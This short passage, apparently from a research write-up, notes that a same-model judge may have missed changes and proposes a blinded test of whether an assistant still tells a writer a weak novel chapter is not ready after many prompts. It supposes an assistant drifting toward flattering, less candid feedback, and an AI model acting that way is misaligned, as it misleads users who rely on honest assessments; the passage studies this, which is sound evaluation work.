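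The judge was the same model, so it may also have missed changes that a person would notice. A direct test of candour would give the assistant the same weak novel chapter many times under its first prompt and its hundredth. People who don't know which prompt was in use would then count how often it says the book isn't ready.
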